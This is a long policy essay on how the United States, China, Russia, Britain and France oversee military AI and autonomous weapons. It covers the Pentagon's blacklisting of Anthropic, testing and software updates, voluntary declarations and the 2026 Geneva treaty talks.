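The demand for "any lawful use" led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic said in a court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the department began to insist on all lawful uses that September. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

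Negotiations failed, and on 4 March 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had traditionally applied that label to foreign adversaries. The company challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked a government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important military operation fail. According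 to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The upheld designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the Pentagon. On 13 October the company asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including one by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

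The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about who should restrict a military's AI. Directive 3000.09 would allow an autonomous weapon built on Claude if it passed the review, while Anthropic's terms would have ruled it out. The Pentagon can argue that elected officials and their appointees should make that choice, and that a commander must know her software will keep working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that operational decisions belong to the military, but he defends the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that current models are not reliable enough for them.

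A supplier's restrictions are a poor substitute for public oversight, since a company can change its terms and the military can turn to a less cautious competitor. But the Pentagon's solution, having suppliers accept any lawful use, makes its internal rules more important. The directive is departmental policy, so the department can waive or rewrite it without a change in the law, and suppliers that had accepted those terms could not object.

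Trump's June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets the memorandum as a response to the dispute. The requirement could improve safety by preventing a supplier from quietly replacing a model that testers had approved, but it would also prevent a company that discovered a dangerous fault from switching the model off on its own.

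### Speed, secrecy and software updates

Officials have less time to find faults when their superiors treat delay as the main danger. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on defences against drones that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

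Urgency is easy to defend here, since soldiers under drone attack may die while they wait for approval, and repeating another service's test may reveal nothing new. The memo also leaves the rules on using the equipment unchanged. But the same pressure to move quickly now extends to attack drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He wants it in place by 1 October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported plans to name a leader for the president to nominate by early January.

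A Senate version of the 2027 defence bill would create a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. In December, it looked doubtful that Congress would support the idea. If the provision passed, testers might work for the commander waiting for the weapon, which would make an independent check by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation more important.

Outsiders can hardly tell how strict the senior review is. In 2019 a department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that in January 2023 an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review. It argued that more openness would build trust and accountability. The department has reasons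 for secrecy, since a list of reviewed weapons would help an enemy prepare. But the review gives rivals little reassurance, because it may never have rejected a weapon.

A weapon's classification may depend on how its owner intends to use it. Just Security notes that some weapons in service can operate fully autonomously but are treated as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. Under the directive, such a weapon can skip senior review if the department intends to use it only semi-autonomously. A commander who wanted to use its autonomous abilities outside the exemptions would need specific approval, but in a war the remaining barrier might be an order or a software setting.

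Updates create a similar problem. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside what the reviewers approved. Smaller changes need only testing. Suppose engineers update the drone's software every week and one update in 100 introduces a dangerous fault. Without tests, the chance that at least one such fault reaches the drone within a year is about 41 per cent. Tests that catch nine in ten of these faults would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. Small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them requiring a new review.

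MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record the models, versions and main datasets they use. These records would help investigators trace an error to a particular update, but they do not determine whether the updated drone still counts as the weapon that the senior officials approved.

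### Why a military might test anyway

Armed forces have reason to test carefully, since an unreliable weapon can lose a battle or kill their own troops. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the new command, made this point in an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that the department would use results from exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in large numbers. The leaders have an interest in defending their programme, but they would also have to answer for weapons that failed.

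This motive is strongest for faults that appear in ordinary use. If the drone often crashes or misses, its operators will complain and the department may stop buying it. But if it misidentifies vehicles only when an enemy jams its sensors during a nuclear crisis, the fault might never appear in exercises, and discovering it in combat would be too late.

A military has even less self-interested reason to worry about weapons that work. A drone that reliably finds and destroys missile launchers would do well in every test, yet it could lead China to disperse its nuclear missiles early in a crisis. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to consider reliability, legality and human judgement, but not a rival's confidence in its second-strike capability. The under secretary for policy could still refuse the drone for that reason.

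## How China, Russia, Britain and France oversee military AI

China, Russia, Britain and France face the same choices as the Pentagon about which military AI to field. Their oversight systems are easiest to compare by who decides, what reviewers examine, who can refuse and what outsiders can see. Araya and He (2024) judged in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* that no nation had produced a coherent policy for governing AI on the battlefield. That judgement was harsh on Britain, whose defence ministry had issued a detailed directive a month earlier, but China and Russia have published much less.

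Unlike the United States, all four states are parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires each of them to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so a rival may not know whether a review took place.

### China

The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It also controls how they buy and test weapons. The final decision on a military AI system therefore probably lies with the commission or with officers it has authorized to decide.

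In 2022 Xi signed new rules on testing military equipment. They require performance tests, operational tests and continued assessment once a weapon is in service. The rules cover equipment in general, and it is unclear how testers apply them to software that changes with every update, or whether testers can stop a system that commanders want.

Some of this software comes from civilian companies and universities, under China's policy of military-civil fusion. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, an article on Russian defence AI by Katarzyna Zysk, describes the Chinese model as connecting science and technology parks to the campuses of large military universities. Using civilian software can make oversight harder, because army testers may have to check a program that a company built for other customers. A Chinese company would also probably find it harder than Anthropic did to resist its government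 publicly, so outsiders would be less likely to learn of a disagreement.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported in September 2026 that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Foreign diplomats therefore know which office to approach in Beijing, whereas in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. But the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not the Foreign Ministry, so the department probably cannot stop the PLA from fielding a weapon.

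Chinese defence specialists have openly discussed the faults of military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on the subject in 2024 and found authors who worried about poor military data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. These articles are good evidence that Chinese experts know about the problems, but weaker evidence of what the PLA does about them. China also faces pressure to adopt AI quickly. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

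PLA writers commonly describe command as a division of labour in which machines calculate and commanders decide. This fits the Communist Party's insistence on absolute control of the army. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, says China's rigid hierarchy discourages low-ranking officers from taking the initiative with American counterparts. Leaders who allow their officers so little initiative may not want to give software more. However, Horowitz argues that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may prefer to rely on machines.

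### Russia

Russia's defence ministry announced in August 2022 that it had created a department to bring AI into weapons development, according to CNA's *ARMY 2022 Recap* (2022), although RUSI dates the department to 2021. European Security & Defence's *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia’s Ground Vehicles* (2023) inferred from the department's duties that it had authority over the use of AI throughout the armed forces. A separate directorate coordinates military research and had supported more than 500 projects by September 2022.

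The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, described development work in TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). He said soldiers in Ukraine were sending back information that helped make weapons "more efficient and smarter". It is unknown whether his department can also reject a weapon. If it can, the same officials both promote and judge the technology.

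In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the Russian Federation said it had adopted a concept in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. It added that administrative documents and training for all categories of military personnel cover humanitarian law, including its application to new weapons. A working paper by the Russian Federation (2026) still referred readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles. A rival cannot learn from the 2022 concept's title who approves a weapon or what tests it must pass.

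Russia has been more specific about who is to blame. In 2024 it told the United Nations that the official who assigns an autonomous weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use. A commander who sent an autonomous drone to hunt missile launchers would therefore be responsible for what it attacked. This gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it does not help them find faults that testers missed.

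The war in Ukraine shows Russian engineers how their systems fail against real jamming, which peacetime exercises can only imitate, but it also creates pressure for quick results. In December 2022 Vladimir Putin called for AI at "all levels of decision-making" in the armed forces. Zysk lists corruption and poor quality control among Russian industry's long-standing problems. Lax testing is therefore likely, though this does not prove that any particular weapon skipped its tests.

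Outsiders also have to allow for exaggeration in Russian claims about autonomous weapons. In June 2023 a Russian air-defence system reportedly found and shot down a Ukrainian aircraft without human help. Zysk writes that such claims need more evidence, because manufacturers want to attract buyers and officials want the army to look modern. Exaggeration could itself be destabilising, because a rival that believed it would think Russian officers had less control over their weapons than they really did.

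### Britain

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It applies to most AI that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defence need, including software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. It therefore covers tracking and planning software, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

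Each project begins with an ethical risk assessment that considers how likely and how serious a harm would be. The service or agency that owns the project can deal with minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

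The rating depends on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended, so it could make a project look safer than it is. Suppose a program picks the wrong target on one mission in 100, and its developers expect an operator to catch 95 per cent of these errors. They would then expect one wrong attack in 2,000 missions. If tired operators in a crisis caught only half of the errors, the real rate would be one in 200, ten times the estimate, and officials too junior for the decision might have approved the project.

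If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophe is possible, those responsible must halt development or use until they can manage the risk. They must also withdraw any system in use that behaves outside acceptable limits. However, the directive lets teams depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. Its covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished.

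The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the first year of putting these rules into practice. Seventeen defence organisations, including the Submarine Delivery Agency and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer must submit a yearly statement backed by evidence. The officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures, but they do not test or certify systems. The ministry considered the work at a "formative stage".

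Outsiders can see much of this system. The ministry publishes the directive and has set up an ethics panel that includes critics. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record briefings by the Army and the submarine agency on how they were applying the policy. The Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioners' handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important guide to what the ministry expects in practice. But the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, so outsiders know who must approve a critical risk but not exactly what counts as one.

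The directive shares a weakness with American policy. Under its covering note, compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does. The directive's list of effects on people ranges from physical harm to effects on food and the environment, but omits effects on a rival's confidence in its own second-strike capability.

### France

France's defence ethics committee (Comité d’éthique de la défense), created in January 2020, gives independent-minded advice on military ethics but cannot approve or block a weapon. The armed forces minister appoints its 18 members for three-year terms, and most of its influence depends on persuading the minister. A 2025 membership list from the committee includes a serving official of the directorate that buys France's weapons.

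The Comité d'éthique de la défense's 2021 opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons partly because they would break the chain of command. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if human commanders kept their role. The French AI news site ActuIA reported that the ministry would study the opinion before the minister commented. The ministry also condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons.

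The committee later considered military AI more broadly in its *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. It explains that French lawyers may review a weapon's legality during preparation, production and operational use. They must review it again if an update changes its functions enough to call their earlier opinion into question. The committee wants such reviews throughout the life of any system in which AI identifies or classifies targets or opens fire. It also recommends testing each system for defined uses and repeating the tests as the system or its uses change.

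The committee recommends that commanders be able to vary how much a system does automatically. During a mass attack, for instance, they might let it handle tasks that people would do at quieter times. The committee also considers it legitimate for an officer to doubt the software's advice and decide differently. This addresses automation bias directly, but officers may not have time to check the advice during a mass attack.

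The ministry created the defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024 to give France sovereign control of AI technology, as part of a strategy to speed up the use of AI in defence. The agency's role is to develop AI, and it is unclear whether it can refuse another service's system. The committee leaves deployment decisions to the officials responsible, so the power to refuse a system probably lies with the minister and senior commanders. Parliament provides some public scrutiny, and a report by the Assemblée nationale discusses the risk of transferring grave decisions to machines.

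### The five systems compared

In this table, entries without a label rest on published texts or official statements.

| State | Who decides | What reviewers examine | Who can refuse | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior Pentagon officials, for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Human judgement, test results and legality | The same officials, unless the deputy secretary waives their review | The directive and some audits, but not which weapons went through review |
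| China | Central Military Commission or its delegates (inferred) | Performance in tests; special checks on AI unknown | The commission (inferred); power of testers unknown | General test rules and diplomatic statements |
| Russia | Defence ministry (inferred) | Humanitarian law; tests of AI unknown | Unknown | Submissions to the United Nations and the title of the 2022 concept |
| Britain | Officials or ministers, depending on the risk | Ethical risk, safety, reliability and legality | Officials at each level of approval | The directive, a progress report and panel minutes, but not the risk toolkit |
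| France | Minister and senior commanders (inferred) | Legality, with further tests recommended by the ethics committee | Minister and senior commanders (inferred) | The committee's opinions and parliamentary reports |

The table shows how much each state discloses, which is a poor measure of how careful it is. Britain's directive, for example, covers more kinds of AI than the Pentagon's, but the Ministry of Defence was still building its oversight system in 2025.

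### Whether domestic controls reassure rivals

The strongest argument for national oversight is that domestic controls can prevent an accident without trust or an agreement between rivals, even if rivals don't know the controls exist.

Reassuring a rival is harder, because it must both learn about the controls and trust them. Published rules may change a rival's opinion very little, since states with lax controls can publish rules too. Suppose a rival thinks a state's controls are equally likely to be strict or lax, and that all states with strict controls and 90 per cent of those with lax ones would publish their rules. Reading the rules should then raise its estimate of the chance that the controls are strict from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

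Evidence that a state has given something up is more convincing. Suppose the rival learns that the state cancelled a promising weapon after a failed review, and that 40 per cent of strict states but only 5 per cent of lax ones would do this. The rival's estimate of the chance that the state is strict should rise to about 89 per cent. If strict controls amount to restraint, that exceeds the two-thirds needed in the assurance game described earlier, which 53 per cent does not. A state could still mislead its rival by cancelling a weapon it never wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma, even certainty that the other side has strict controls would not be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

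Showing such evidence can help an enemy. If Britain revealed that a drone had failed its review because a certain kind of jamming disrupted it, an enemy would know what equipment to buy. Revealing rules can also help an attacker. An opponent who knows that an officer must confirm every shot could send more missiles than the officer can consider. The French idea of varying automation avoids this problem, but it also prevents a rival from knowing how much human control there is on a given day.

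States could reduce these drawbacks by publishing who may reject a system and how many they have rejected, without naming the systems or their faults. A rival would then know that the review had consequences, but not whether the rejected systems mattered, and would still have to trust the figures. The British directive calls for as much transparency as security allows, but the benefits it describes are mainly greater trust among allies, suppliers and the public. Reassuring a rival may require different information, such as what happens to a system that behaves dangerously in a crisis.

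Openness can also make a careful state look careless. American auditors reported that some AI projects did not match the Pentagon's principles, and the British ministry admitted that its system was immature. A closed state may have the same problems that nobody publishes. A rival that compared states by their reported failures could therefore wrongly conclude that the closed state's weapons were safer.

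### Why a closed system may still be strict

A secretive state can still control its weapons closely, and leaders who fear coups or disobedience have strong reasons to do so. For much of the Cold War, Soviet leaders entrusted nuclear warheads to special custodians separate from the units that would fire them, and outsiders could see little of these arrangements. China's leaders may be equally unwilling to let a commander, or a computer program, start an attack without their permission. A centralised system can also withdraw a faulty weapon quickly once its leaders decide to.

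But this argument is mostly about obedience, and a tightly controlled weapon can still be unreliable. The Soviet state guarded its warheads carefully, yet it relied on Oko, the warning system that falsely reported an American attack in 1983. In a rigid hierarchy, testers may hesitate to tell a senior officer that his favoured project has failed. Auditors, journalists and legislators can sometimes discover such failures in an open system, though secrecy limits them too.

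The most reasonable assumption is therefore that Chinese and Russian leaders want control over military AI, but the quality of their testing remains uncertain. American planners who treat that uncertainty as proof of carelessness may prepare for accidents that Chinese testers have already prevented, while those who assume the testing is strict may be unprepared when a weapon malfunctions.

Rivals also describe their controls in different terms. Britain bases its policy on "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia rejects the British term, saying it has no general relation to law. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals The Straits Times reported, wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of meaningful human control. Otherwise, he warns, both could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine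 autonomy.

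## Shared guidelines and the talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Governments have promised human control in shared texts, though they mean different things by it. Some of these texts are voluntary, and a government joins one by declaring that it will follow it. Since 2014, states have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, and many now want to add binding rules to it, mainly to protect civilians. These rules would not necessarily make the United States, Russia and China less likely to strike one another.

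### Voluntary texts on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers military AI in general, including the planning and tracking software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Governments that endorse it promise to review whether new weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives and train people to avoid automation bias. They also promise to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration required little new of the Pentagon, which already had similar policies, but probably more of small states that had no rules.

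In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague. Governments there endorsed a short call to action that encouraged states to write national strategies and keep people responsible for decisions. The blueprint from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific, with passages on legal reviews, human involvement and nuclear weapons. The principles from the third, held in A Coruña in February 2026, also covered clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

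As the texts became more detailed, the great powers stopped endorsing them. China endorsed the first but not the second, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the third. The added detail may not be the main reason, since the American government changed between the last two summits and the new administration was loosening its own rules. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma in which they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did.

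China had presented its own proposals in December 2021, when its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, brought a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Geneva treaty. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li said China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Sabah's *Çin'den flaş yapay zeka çağrısı! Acil olarak belirli kurallara bağlanması gerekiyor* reports that China argued regulating military AI would build trust between countries, contribute to global strategic stability, prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns. China also wanted safety checks to keep AI weapons under human control at all times, and a multilateral mechanism for developing rules. Li added that great powers in particular should be cautious about developing such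 weapons.

This paper emphasizes strategic stability more than most of the Western texts do, but its central promise, to oppose "absolute superiority", is hard to apply. Nobody has said how large a lead would count as absolute, and a state that is behind can make this promise without giving up any program it wants.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed its first general resolution on military AI, resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on what military AI means for international peace and security. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, sent a submission on keeping military AI within existing law and finding areas that need further rules, according to EIN Presswire's *China*. A second resolution, in 2025, provided for informal discussions in Geneva. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and no state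 has to send its views.

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position paper (2021) | China only | Not open for endorsement | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain and France | China and Russia | Governments promise to publish suitable information, with no deadline or reviewer |
| The Hague call to action (2023) | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia and Israel | None |
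| Seoul blueprint (2024) | About 60 states, including the United States | China and Russia | None |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | 159 states voted in favour | Russia and North Korea voted against | States may send views |
| A Coruña principles (2026) | 35 of the 85 governments present, including Britain and France | The United States, China and Russia | Governments may share information |

No outside body checks whether governments follow these texts. The American auditors who found projects that did not match the Pentagon's principles were working for Congress under American law. A government without such auditors could endorse the Political Declaration without testing any of its military AI, and the other endorsers might never find out.

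### What "human control" commits a state to

Nearly every government in these debates supports human control over weapons. In early September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a text about autonomous weapons that calls for human judgement and control so that the weapons' use complies with the law of war. Diplomats discussed the text a few days later. The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, may contain errors, but it shows that the diplomats understood the text very differently from one another.

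Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law, but said that states should decide its form for themselves. Italy noted that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Mexico wanted a clearer definition. Cuba regretted that the text did not require meaningful control throughout a weapon's life. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

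These differences matter for the drone described earlier, which circles for hours and attacks any missile launcher of a certain model. Russia could consider choosing the area and the type of target enough control. Turkey's interpretation, which doesn't require constant supervision, would also allow the drone. Campaigners who want "meaningful human control" would object to a long search over a wide area. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

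China has defined these weapons much more narrowly. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with an off switch would not have all five features, so China could support a ban on weapons that do and still build the drone.

A more precise rule would have settled part of this disagreement. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the United States and Russia removed from the September draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The remaining wording was vague enough for every government to accept.

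Such vagueness can be useful in a broad political statement, but it is risky when the words describe how weapons behave. Suppose Chinese officers take an American promise of human control to mean that a person approves every attack. If an American drone then sinks a Chinese patrol boat by mistake, the officers will conclude that somebody ordered it. They might respond more cautiously if they knew that the drone had chosen the target by itself.

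### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. States add rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, in separate agreements called protocols. A state can join the convention without accepting every protocol.

The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Even if each party had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent. Real governments do not act independently, and some object far more often than others. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to stop proposals for binding negotiations. The parties last restricted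 a new type of weapon in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers, although in 2003 they added rules on clearing unexploded munitions.

Consensus also allows a major military power to take part without fearing that a majority will outvote it on its own weapons. India and Japan both told the September meeting that they valued the convention because the major powers belong to it.

The issue of autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013 through a report to the Human Rights Council, as Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Experts held three informal meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

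In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under them, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should assess risks and guard against hacking and theft. The principles also protect peaceful uses of the technology. They do not ban any specific weapon, which helps explain why all the military powers could accept them.

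In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding political statement, so states could discuss the contents without first settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He gave the group a draft, known as the rolling text, which he kept revising.

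The group first had to agree on which weapons it was discussing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description resembles the Pentagon's definition and covers many more weapons than China's five features would.

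#### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two parts. One would ban autonomous weapons that no state could use acceptably, and the other would regulate the rest. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people directly. For the others, it has suggested limits on the types of target and on where and how long the weapons operate, with people able to supervise and deactivate them in time.

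Under the ICRC's version, a state could probably keep the launcher-hunting drone. The drone attacks vehicles rather than people, so the ban would not cover it if its behaviour was predictable enough. The state might still have to shorten the drone's search, keep it away from towns and give an operator a reliable way to stop it.

On 4 September 2026, the final day of the group's work, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was uncertain. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, but Brazil said that the final text had lost its references to the reliability, predictability and traceability of these weapons, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. Brazil also said that the text did not recognise that existing law forbids weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate or limit. Austria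 complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the text.

France and Spain said the report still followed the two-part approach, but Cuba said it did not.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and supporters of a treaty saw the seventh, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, as their best opportunity. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict mandate, according to a summary of Guardian reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). An Irish-led group proposed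 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

Also in October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. After the conference, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument", Anews reported. A similar committee resolution had won 156 votes a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The General Assembly text that resulted from it only asked the parties to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". If the ICRC's description is right, support held steady even though the request was stronger.

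An instrument can be non-binding, so the 163 votes may include states that do not want a binding treaty. At least 35 of those states could not have voted in Geneva because they are not among the convention's 128 parties. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 states in Geneva supported binding rules within a fairly short time.

#### What the main military powers wanted

Russia rejected new rules most firmly. In September it said that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. It also argued that such weapons could reduce harm by being used more precisely. It wanted the experts to keep discussing the subject under the convention and called discussion in any other forum counterproductive.

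The United States praised the experts' definition and their explanation of human judgement, but asked for much more work on how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year and separate groups for legal and technical questions. By November it was suggesting a five-year timetable. According to RBC-Ukraine, American delegates told the conference that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at that month's APEC summit.

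In September, China said little beyond supporting the continued development of rules and asking for a mandate that everyone could accept. Unlike Russia and the United States, it was among the states at the conference that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But China risked little by taking this position while Russia was likely to block a protocol anyway. China also considers only a narrow set of weapons unacceptable, which would have given it room to bargain over the protocol's contents.

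Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Reuters. It has published less about its reasons than Russia has.

France looked for a compromise with both binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. This may explain why RBC-Ukraine counts France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law, although both, unlike Britain, had joined the October call for negotiations.

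#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

When the conference opened on the Monday, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and delegates had to talk informally instead of in official sessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and he is plainly disappointed by the result, but his account of the wording is the most detailed available.

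| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or one or more instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
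| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

Russian delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, but diplomats told the Guardian that only the Russians had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because Washington wanted a slower process with fewer commitments, and Russia's refusal meant the United States didn't have to decide whether to block a text that nearly everyone else supported.

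The final decision gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

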